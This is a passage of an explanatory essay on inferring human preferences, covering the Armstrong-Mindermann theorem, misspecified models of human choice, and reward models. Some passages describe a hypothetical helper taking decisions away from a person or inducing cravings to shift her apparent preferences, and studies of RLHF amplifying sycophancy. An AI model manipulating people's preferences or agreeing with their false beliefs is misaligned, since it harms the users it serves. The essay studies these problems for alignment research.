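| Indifferent | Salad 0, cake 0 | Salad 0, cake 0 | Takes salad in the shop and cake on the sofa, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | Salad 1, cake 0 | Salad 0, cake 1 | Takes the higher number |
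| Anti-greedy | Salad −1, cake 0 | Salad 0, cake −1 | Takes the lower number |
| Flipped | Salad −1, cake −0.6 | Salad −1, cake −0.6 | Reverses the signs, adds 0.5 to cake on the sofa, then takes the higher number |

All five pairs make her buy salad and order cake. The flipped planner, for example, turns −1 and −0.6 back into 1 and 0.6, then does what the reasonable planner does.

A friend who wanted to maximize her reward would treat her very differently under each pair. Under the reasonable pair, he would hide the cake menu and serve salad on the sofa, which is better for her by 0.4. Under the indifferent pair, nothing he did would matter. Under the greedy pair, he would serve salad in the shop and cake on the sofa, which could save her some trouble but never improve on her choices. Under the anti-greedy pair, he would serve cake in the shop and salad on the sofa, because she always picks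 what she likes least. Under the flipped pair, he would serve cake everywhere, since −0.6 is better than −1, though if an empty plate is worth 0, serving nothing would be better still.

With only two situations, the greedy pair looks sensible because it matches the reading on which her taste changes between Saturday and Tuesday. But an observer has to apply the same recipe to everything she does. If she misreads the menu, takes the wrong bus and drops her keys down a drain, the greedy pair gives her a reward of 1 for each. Armstrong said in a talk on the theorem that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to treat every decision in a person's life this way, as the best she could have made. Gorman and Armstrong warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) that an AI system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values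 and then promote them.

Finding the reasonable pair wouldn't make a helper safe either. Because the woman doesn't always do what is best by her own reward function, a helper could raise her reward by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a helper might change what she appears to want. Suppose an app could show her pictures that made her crave something cheap and easy to deliver. The helper would see a small chance that the craving was a real preference. If the craving is easy enough to satisfy, and satisfying it does her little harm by her original preferences, creating it could raise the reward the helper expects.

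### The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. An observer who applies Occam's razor in this form gives shorter descriptions a higher probability before seeing any evidence, usually halving the probability for each extra bit. This often helps the observer choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Someone who has seen a thousand digits alternate between 0 and 1 can't rule out any continuation, but the shortest program that fits those digits continues to alternate.

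The proof starts from any compatible pair, including the simplest one, whatever it is. A short program can turn the pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. To make the indifferent pair, it wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and attaches a reward of zero. To make the greedy pair, it writes a function that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if not, and attaches the instruction to pick the highest number. To make the anti-greedy pair, it adds minus signs to both halves of the greedy pair. If these conversions never add more than c bits, then

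K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the simplest account of a person takes a million bits and c is 200. Then each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200.

The flipped pair is even easier to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), the original policy. The program only has to insert two minus signs, and inserting them again restores the original pair, so the two versions differ in length by at most c bits. Engineers have met this problem in practice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers training a planner and a reward function together, and finds no way to tell an agent who maximises a reward from one who minimises its negative.

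A few bits can still matter. If the reasonable pair is ten bits shorter than the flipped one, it starts out 1,024 times more probable, and a helper who maximised expected reward would act on it. But the ten bits could just as easily favour the flipped pair. An engineer can describe the woman as seeking pleasure or as avoiding discomfort, and which description is shorter depends partly on the conventions of the programming language. More evidence wouldn't correct the mistake because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions keep the same relative probability.

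### Is the reasonable pair more complex?

The inequality shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pair, but it doesn't show that the reasonable pair is more complex than they are. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, Occam's razor would select it over the degenerate ones, though only narrowly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair isn't close to the simplest.

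The main argument is that the reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about bias. From it, an observer can calculate how far each of the woman's choices falls short of her best option, which is 0 in the shop and 0.4 on the sofa. For a real person, the observer would need such a number for every situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the shortfall is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

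They also argue that a policy doesn't contain this information, because people disagree about what counts as a bias. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. And although people have thought about human rationality for a very long time, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring someone's preferences and errors from her behaviour.

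In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues more briefly that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her policy. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) gives the example of someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where her best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she bids 6 for a bar described as "sweet". She may value it at 6, or she may value it at 5 and bid 1 more because of the word. Her value and bias can't be worked out from the bid alone, although together they determine it.

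However, the reasonable pair can contain more information than the policy without being longer than the shortest program for the policy. A short program that prints the first million digits of pi contains a particular method of calculating them, which the digits themselves don't, but it is far shorter than a list of the digits. Similarly, if the woman's brain works by combining a reward function with a biased planner, the shortest program for her policy might be one that runs the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would then be slightly longer.

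The argument about bias is meant to exclude this. If no short program can compute her shortfalls from her policy, the reasonable pair must be longer than the policy, because the pair yields both the policy and the shortfalls. The submitted version of the paper assumed that no short program could do this, which the NeurIPS reviewer called a strong and unjustified assumption. The reviewer found the authors' explanation in their response convincing and raised the paper's score. But if the shortest program for her policy already contains a reward function and a planner, a short program could extract them and compute the shortfalls. So the argument works only if her brain isn't arranged that way, which the critic disputes.

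The disagreements between observers are better evidence for the conjecture. The length of the shortest program for someone's behaviour doesn't depend on who is observing it. If American and Indian observers would settle on different reasonable pairs, at most one pair can be the simplest, unless they tie. It would also be a coincidence if the shortest program for a brain divided exactly where people distinguish wanting from error. None of this is proof. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper offered no experiments on people, and noted that existing methods perform well despite the ambiguity. That is true when a machine only has to imitate an expert, since even the greedy pair reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it is less reassuring when the machine has to do better than the person it learned from.

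### Other programming languages and other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. For any two languages, the complexities they assign differ by at most a constant, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which the conversions add at most c bits, and call a language reasonable if c seems intuitively low. They have good reason to expect c to be low in ordinary languages, where reversing a sign or looping through a list of actions takes a line or two.

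The NeurIPS reviewer was less sure and asked for an upper limit on the constant c. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so there are about a million times as many within 20 bits of the minimum as at the minimum. If c is large, a pair could be "among the simplest" in the paper's sense even though a great many other pairs are simpler. The published version gives no figure for c. The inequality still holds, but it is less informative without a limit on c.

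Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. Penalising running time would count against the greedy planner, which chooses from a menu of 20 dishes by checking each dish against the policy, and so runs the policy 20 times. The penalty would not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the greedy planner can be almost as fast if it can read the program for the reward function, because it would detect that the program contains the policy and run the policy directly.

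Some people suggested limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. The first limit would not exclude the greedy pair, which already has a very simple planner, and the second would not exclude the indifferent pair, which already has a very simple reward function. Another suggestion was to require the planner and reward function to be about equally complex. That would rule out the three standard degenerate pairs, but not combinations of them. An observer could, for example, treat the woman as indifferent in the shop and greedy on the sofa, and divide the rest of her life between the two so that the planner and reward function were equally complex.

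### The comparison with physics

If simplicity fails here, one might expect it to fail in physics too. A physicist explains events by laws and initial conditions, much as an observer explains a policy by a planner and a reward function. The physicist could instead use empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. This theory would be only slightly longer than the shortest description of the events, yet few people would conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

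*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that two theories that make all the same predictions are equally useful for prediction, so choosing the wrong one does no harm. For example, an engineer could plot a satellite's orbit using either general relativity or a rival theory, mentioned in *Learning human preferences*, in which angels push particles exactly as Einstein's equations require. But a friend who chooses the wrong one of two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour may serve the woman the wrong dinner every night.

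This doesn't fully separate the two cases, because physicists also want to know what would have happened from different initial conditions, which a list of actual events doesn't show. But physicists can often set up those conditions and watch, whereas an observer can't so easily give the woman a different reward function to see what her planner does with it.

Armstrong draws a related contrast with Dennett in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Dennett's interpreter attributes preferences to predict behaviour, while a helper does so to satisfy them. If two interpretations predict behaviour equally well, the interpreter can use either, but the helper still has to choose which preferences to satisfy.

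### Looking inside the agent

All these results assume that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show what other information an observer might have. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is probably stronger.

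For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but the programs that would produce the call are different. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Someone who could read the program would know what Alice wanted, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way.

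Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without some rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. *Learning human preferences* agrees, arguing that simplicity is a good guide to the mechanism behind an agent's behaviour, but not to which parts of that mechanism to label "belief" or "preference". An observer may be able to swap the two labels without changing the diagram of the mechanism. The simplest labelling may put nearly everything in the part that selects actions, so that the preferences have no effect, as with the indifferent planner.

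A reader of the post objected that the right labels might also be the simplest. When two hockey teams change ends, each begins to attack the opposite goal. An observer who has separated what the players want from how they play can describe the change in a sentence, while one who hasn't must describe all their movements again. The reader argued that if people find the distinction useful for this reason, an AI system should too. Armstrong replied that people find the distinction easy because they already have a theory of mind, a capacity for attributing mental states to others. He said it might or might not be simple for a system without one, and thought the question worth testing. Armstrong and Mindermann had noted that people often agree about one another's preferences and errors, although the theorem applies to people too. They concluded that people must share normative assumptions about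 what counts as wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation.

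## What goes wrong when the model of human choice is wrong

We can't separate what a person wants from how she chooses by observing her behaviour or by favouring the simplest explanation of it, so engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume a simple planner, such as one that always takes the best action. Real people don't choose so simply, and researchers disagree about how much harm a small mistake in the assumed planner does.

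### Three standard models

An engineer describes the agent's surroundings as a set of states. In state s the agent takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with some probability and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it. The value of an action, Q*(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes a in state s and the best actions afterwards.

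Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common models of how she chooses. Under optimality, she takes only actions with the highest Q*. Boltzmann rationality has the same form as before, with Q* in place of expected utility:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q*(s, a))

Under maximal causal entropy, she follows the policy that maximises the expected value of

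Σ γ^t × (R + α × H)

where t counts the steps, H is the entropy of her choice at each step (a measure of its unpredictability) and α is the weight she gives it.

The second and third models can make different predictions about which action she will take more often. Suppose she can walk to a café with one dish, worth 1 to her, or to a canteen with four dishes, each worth 0.5. There is no discounting, and β and α are both 1. Under Boltzmann rationality, she compares the best dish in each place and picks the café 62 per cent of the time. Under maximal causal entropy, the number of dishes raises the canteen's value to ln(4 × e^0.5), or about 1.89, so she goes there 71 per cent of the time.

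### What the right model leaves unidentified

Even with unlimited data and the right model, an observer can't recover the whole reward function. If an optimal agent always takes cake over salad, she may like cake slightly more or she may hate salad. The observer learns which actions are best but not how the others compare.

The other two models reveal more, because an agent who sometimes takes every action shows by her frequencies how far apart the options are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that only two kinds of change to the reward function leave her behaviour the same. One is potential shaping:

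R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose Φ is 10 at the gym and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Entering the gym then adds 9 to her reward, and leaving at the next step subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 when she decides whether to go in, and the two changes cancel. We can infer from her visits how much she values the whole trip, but not whether she enjoys the exercise or the relief of leaving.

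The other change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If a delivered cake arrives fresh half the time and stale half the time, ordering one is worth 1 on average whether she values a fresh cake at 2 and a stale one at 0, or the reverse.

Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer watched her. If β or α is unknown, the only further uncertainty is a positive number that multiplies every reward, and this doesn't affect the ranking either. An observer with the right model can therefore rank all her policies correctly in that environment.

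The ranking may not hold in another environment. If the bakery improves and nine cakes in ten arrive fresh, delivery is worth 1.8 to someone who likes fresh cake and 0.2 to someone who likes it stale. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function learned with a perfectly accurate model can rank policies in exactly the reverse of the true order when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Watching the same person in several environments can reduce this ambiguity.

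### Cake on two evenings in three

Suppose a woman can have salad or cake every evening and takes cake on two evenings out of three. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality calculates

β × (u(cake) − u(salad)) = ln(P(cake) ÷ P(salad)) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

With β at 1, he concludes that cake is worth 0.69 more to her than salad. She may regret the cake every time, but the formula doesn't account for regret. An observer who assumes she is optimal makes a different mistake by concluding that she has no preference, since an optimal agent alternates only between equally good options.

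Suppose salad is really worth 1 more to her than cake, and temptation adds 1.69 to cake when she chooses. A helper who trusts the Boltzmann estimate will serve cake every evening. This replaces salad on one evening in three, so he expects it to make her better off by 0.23 an evening on average, but it actually makes her worse off by 0.33.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) study which mistakes an observer can make about how a person chooses and still be sure of a good result. They assume that the observer has unlimited data, that he knows the correct discount factor and transition probabilities, and that the person never does anything his model rules out. The result must hold for every reward function she might have. The table shows when he can be sure of inferring a reward function with the same best policies as hers, and when he can be sure of inferring one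 that ranks all policies as hers does.

| Model he assumes | Best policies are right if | Whole ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | She really is optimal and takes every best action some of the time | Never, except with one state and two actions |
| Boltzmann rationality | She takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | She is Boltzmann-rational, even if he has β wrong |
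| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition is known | She fits the model, even if he has α wrong |

Under the optimality model, the observer assumes that whatever a person does is the best thing she could have done, which leaves no room for mistakes. The Boltzmann model leaves much more room when the observer is inferring her best policy, since it covers any pattern of error in which her most frequent choice is still her best one. It doesn't cover someone who prefers salad but usually takes cake.

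An observer who ranks a person's preferences by how often she chooses each option can identify her favourite correctly and still get the rest of the ranking wrong. Suppose she ranks salad first, soup second and cake third, but chooses salad 50 per cent of the time, cake 30 per cent and soup 20 per cent. The observer correctly infers that salad is her favourite, but he puts cake above soup. If the salad runs out, he will serve her cake when she would prefer soup.

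### A slightly wrong discount factor

With any of the three models, an observer who has the discount factor or the transition probabilities wrong may also be wrong about which policies are best. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that even a similar ranking of policies isn't guaranteed, however small the error in the discount factor. In 2023 they had supposed that a small error would leave the ranking similar.

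Suppose a woman leaving work can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at the gym. The exercise itself is worth −10 to her, and feeling better at the next step is worth 11. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the gym is worth −10 + 0.90 × 11 = −0.1, and she goes straight home slightly more often than not.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the correct β can infer the figure of −0.1 from her choices. But suppose he thinks her discount factor is 0.91 when it is 0.90. He could conclude that she values the exercise at 100 and the next step at −110, because 100 − 0.91 × 110 = −0.1. With her real discount factor, those rewards would make the gym worth 100 − 0.90 × 110 = 1, which is better than going home, although she actually prefers going home.

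Using 0.91 throughout doesn't solve the problem. Her true rewards would then make the gym worth −10 + 0.91 × 11 = 0.01, slightly better than going home, but every reward function he could infer makes the gym worse than going home.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are close to 0.5 apart. They showed in 2024 that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about what he could expect from a reward function picked at random. This result holds for any model of choice that potential shaping doesn't affect, including all three standard ones. It assumes that the agent's actions affect what happens next and that the observer hasn't ruled out any reward functions in advance.

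They prove the same result for slightly wrong transition probabilities, using the kind of change that made it unclear whether the woman liked her cake fresh or stale. Observers will probably make at least one of these mistakes, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounters is an open question.

A small error in the observed behaviour can also matter. If one woman takes cake on 51 per cent of evenings and another on 49 per cent, the Boltzmann model gives them opposite preferences. Mistakes about near ties may do little harm, so the observer might want to exclude reward functions that make hardly any difference. Skalse and Abate show that requiring the rewards to be large doesn't exclude them, because large rewards can almost cancel, like the 100 and the −110. This result holds for every model in which behaviour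 changes continuously with the reward function, as long as the observer allows all reward functions of some given size.

These are all worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions, however odd, is enough to break a guarantee. An observer who knows more can do better. If he knows that exercise makes the woman feel 10 worse at first, he infers that she feels about 10.9 better afterwards, which is close to the true 11. If he knows that only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But he has to be right about what he excludes, and few people's wants are simple enough to exclude much with confidence.

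### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much a wrong model matters in typical cases. They used simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether an observer has inferred it correctly. A rational agent in their simulations works out the value V of each state from the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

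The sum is over the possible next states. Chan and colleagues created biased agents by changing one part of the equation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Biased version |
|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | The agent is Boltzmann-rational |
| Probabilities, P | She misjudges how far she controls events, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Reward, R | She gives losses a different weight from gains, and large amounts matter less than in proportion |
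| Adding present and future reward | She cares about the best moment and not the total |
| Discounting | She discounts too steeply, discounts hyperbolically or looks only a few steps ahead |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so the observer had 64 reward functions to choose from. The observer watched up to 30 steps and then updated his probabilities by Bayes' theorem. His score was the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to the true reward function, so lower was better. If he starts with all 64 equally likely and learns nothing, he scores ln 64, or about 4.2. If he becomes convinced of a wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of only 0.001, his score rises to 6.9.

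When the observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, he did much worse than with the correct model, and sometimes worse than if he had ignored their behaviour. In a small grid, for example, an agent who looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a more distant one. The observer assumes she has considered both and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

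More surprisingly, an observer who knew an agent's bias could learn more from her than from a rational agent. For every type of bias except distorted rewards, at least one degree of bias let the observer infer the reward function better than rational behaviour did. Random noise is the clearest example. A rational agent who prefers salad takes it every time, whether she likes it slightly more or much more, but a Boltzmann-rational agent takes it more often the more she likes it.

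In a driving simulation, drivers with one of four possible reward functions had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. Watching the shortsighted drivers gave the observer 0.70 nats of information about the reward function, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.004 for the others.

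The comparison somewhat favours biased agents, because it uses the best degree of each bias, and many other degrees made inference harder. The observer also had to know exactly how the agent was biased to get the full benefit, though knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. Even mistaking one kind of shortsightedness for another did less harm than ignoring the shortsightedness. Real people, however, combine many biases, including some that nobody has described.

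### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about imperfect models, although they begin with a negative result. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, like pressure on a throttle, an observer can infer a badly wrong reward function even if the person differs only very slightly from his model. In their contrived example, the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that she is unusually likely to choose the precise throttle settings the observer happens to record.

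They then give conditions that rule out such cases. There must be a single set of reward parameters, θ, that best fits the data under the true model of the person. Both the true model and the assumed one must also be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that as a reward goes up, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't move her towards vanilla. Under these conditions,

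expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

where D measures how far her behaviour differs from the observer's model in the states she visits, and c measures how strongly log-concave the models are. Halving D halves the largest error the observer has to fear.

Hong and colleagues also work out a limit on D when the observer has the discount factor wrong:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) ÷ ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ))

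This limit can be very weak. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is about 4.4. If D were that large, her choices would typically be about 80 times more likely than the model predicted. So the formula does not rule out a large error even when the discount factor is only slightly wrong.

The errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments were much smaller than this. In three grid environments and a game called Lunar Lander, simulated agents misjudged how the world worked or discounted future rewards too steeply, and small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were expert pilots would tend to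 misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into the observer's model, its estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. They could check this only because they had placed the pad themselves. They also gave the observer the imitation policy, whereas an observer would normally have to discover how people behave.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well, so the first condition fails. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing the ranking of policies, and two reward functions with tiny parameters can be close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues don't show that people usually satisfy log-concavity, and they give a simple navigation problem that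 violates it.

The two sets of results are compatible because they assume different amounts of prior knowledge. In Lunar Lander, the observer knows that the player wants to land on a pad and has to find only the pad's position, which is a single number. This rules out the large, cancelling rewards that caused trouble in the gym example. Engineers can reasonably expect a better model of a person's mistakes to help when they know the form of her goal, but they know much less about that form when they want to learn what she values in general.

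### Raters and language models

Developers of language models make a similar assumption when they fit a reward function, which they call a reward model, to raters' comparisons of answers. The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952:

P(rater picks answer 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. If raters pick one of two answers two times in three, its reward comes out 0.69 higher, as the cake's did, whether they picked it because it was more accurate or because it flattered them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes how reward models trained this way often give long answers high scores, regardless of how helpful they are.

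Hiring more raters removes random errors but not shared ones. Suppose two answers are equally good, four raters in five choose between them at random, and the fifth picks the more agreeable one 90 per cent of the time. The more agreeable answer then wins 58 per cent of comparisons and receives a reward 0.32 higher, however many raters there are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters who are distressed because of their working conditions, but supports it with illustrative numbers rather than measurements.

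Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured a different bias, sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added a user's mistake, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

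Training on such a reward makes the problem worse. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20 per cent of the time before training, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than corrections. After training, it will agree 29 per cent of the time if k is 1 and 65 per cent of the time if k is 4. A model that almost never agrees before training changes much less.

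To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues had a language model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more candidates, the share of sycophantic answers rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

The experiments show that a biased reward changes the model's answers, but not that the raters caused the bias. A reward model might also score false answers highly because it can't distinguish them from true ones. To link the bias to raters, Shapira and colleagues rely on a proof and on an earlier study, which found that people tend to choose answers that match a user's beliefs even after allowing for accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices. It shows that agreement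 earns a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correction is above zero.

How often agreement wins doesn't determine whether the reward favours it on average. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60 per cent of the time but beats a tenth correction only 1 per cent of the time. Its average log-odds of winning are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) ÷ 10, or about −0.1, so the reward favours correction on average even though raters usually prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

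Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second cause matters most when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, though they haven't tested this. The cause affects what we can infer from the ratings, because a rater who shares the mistake may want accurate answers but fail to recognise them, while one who values kindness may be choosing what she wants.

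Their proposed remedy treats both cases alike. Developers would reduce the reward for any answer that agrees with a false claim, by just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. Developers would need a reliable way to tell when an answer agrees with a claim and whether that claim is false. They would also have to decide in advance that agreeing with a false claim is a mistake even when raters prefer it.

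## Learning biases and preferences together

An engineer who assumes the wrong planner can infer the wrong preferences, so several researchers have tried to infer both together. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary, so the researchers have to rule out most pairs of planner and reward function in advance. Some allow only a few kinds of error, and others rely on what people say about their own mistakes.

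### Walking past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues give their program a record of how someone walked across a small map with a few restaurants on it. The program compares a large number of possible walkers. Each has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a level of random noise and an attitude to the future. She may not discount the future at all, or she may discount it hyperbolically and be either naive or sophisticated about her later choices. The program then applies Bayes' theorem:

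P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker)

Before it has any data, it treats every value of each quantity, within fixed limits, as equally probable.

Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which allows for food that is tempting now and unpleasant afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 10 at first and −9 a step later, while a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 0 at first and 6 a step later. The walker multiplies any utility d steps away by 1/(1 + d). One doughnut shop is four steps from where she starts. The café is seven steps away, and the shortest route to it passes a second doughnut shop.

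At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is worth 10/5 − 9/6 = 0.5 to her and the café is worth 6/9 ≈ 0.67, so a naive walker sets off for the café. Four steps later, the second doughnut shop is one step away and worth 10/2 − 9/3 = 2. The café is three steps away and worth only 6/5 = 1.2, so she goes in for a doughnut.

A sophisticated walker knows from the start that this would happen. If a detour of nine steps avoids the second shop, it is worth 6/11 to her, or about 0.55. That is slightly more than the nearer doughnut shop is worth, so she takes the detour. If the detour took eleven steps, it would be worth only 0.46, and she would go to the nearer doughnut shop instead.

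The naive walker ignored the nearer doughnut shop, which would be odd for someone who knew the map and just wanted doughnuts. If the program assumes she knows the map, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café better than doughnuts, but not by too much. In the example, the café meal has to be worth between 4.5 and 10, because below 4.5 she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 10 she would have walked past the second one.

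The same reasoning can favour an option that the walker chooses less often. In another test, she ends up with doughnuts on two walks out of three and takes the long way round to the café on the other. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and this figure rises when Evans and colleagues make very noisy walkers less probable at the outset. A program that doesn't allow for inconsistency over time infers that she prefers doughnuts. It has to treat her detour as noise, so it is little help in predicting where she will go next.

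Evans and colleagues can choose between interpretations of the walks because they consider only a few kinds of walker. Every walker they consider tries to get what she wants, which rules out one who hates the café and plans her route to get what she least wants. They also assume that a restaurant is worth the same to her on every walk. If her tastes could vary from day to day, a change of taste would fit all three walks perfectly.

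To check whether the program's inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the walker take either the naive or the sophisticated route. They knew that she had accurate information, and they had already seen her go to the café twice. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to those that said she gave in to temptation or took the detour to avoid it. The other explanations included wanting a change and liking a long walk.

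In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing anything about the walker's tastes or beliefs. False beliefs and ordinary preferences now did better than temptation, and the program's top three explanations were the same as people's. Temptation does worse because it explains the route only if the walker's utilities fall within a narrow range. If the café meal in the example could be worth anything from 0 to 20 with equal probability, only about 28 per cent of naive walkers would take that route. Someone who wants doughnuts and doesn't know about the nearer shop would take it across a much wider range of utilities.

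In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 27 of them (54 per cent) judged that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the program's figure of 0.59. But 50 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 27 heads about one time in three. The result is therefore weak evidence that people think she prefers the café, and better evidence that they don't just count visits.

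### Learning the planner from examples

An observer who considers only a fixed list of biases can misjudge a person's preferences if the relevant bias is missing. Suppose a student underestimates how long a paper will take. She starts a month early, expects to finish in two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. A helper acting on this conclusion might delete her draft to let her write it again.

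Rohin Shah and colleagues give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, and they tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their program takes in the behaviour of simulated people in thousands of small mazes, each with seven squares that carry rewards or penalties. A neural network acts as the planner. It takes a maze and a set of rewards and predicts how the person will move. The program can adjust the network until its predictions match the behaviour, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

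They first assume that a person plans in the same way in every maze. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one maze to the next, but a person who seeks rewards could still look like one who seeks penalties. So they add one of two assumptions. In one version, they give the program the true rewards in 7,000 mazes, and it learns the planner from those and then infers the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, they give it no rewards but assume that people are nearly rational. They train the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

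Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards that the method inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the average over all 12 types of simulated person and the scores for four of them.

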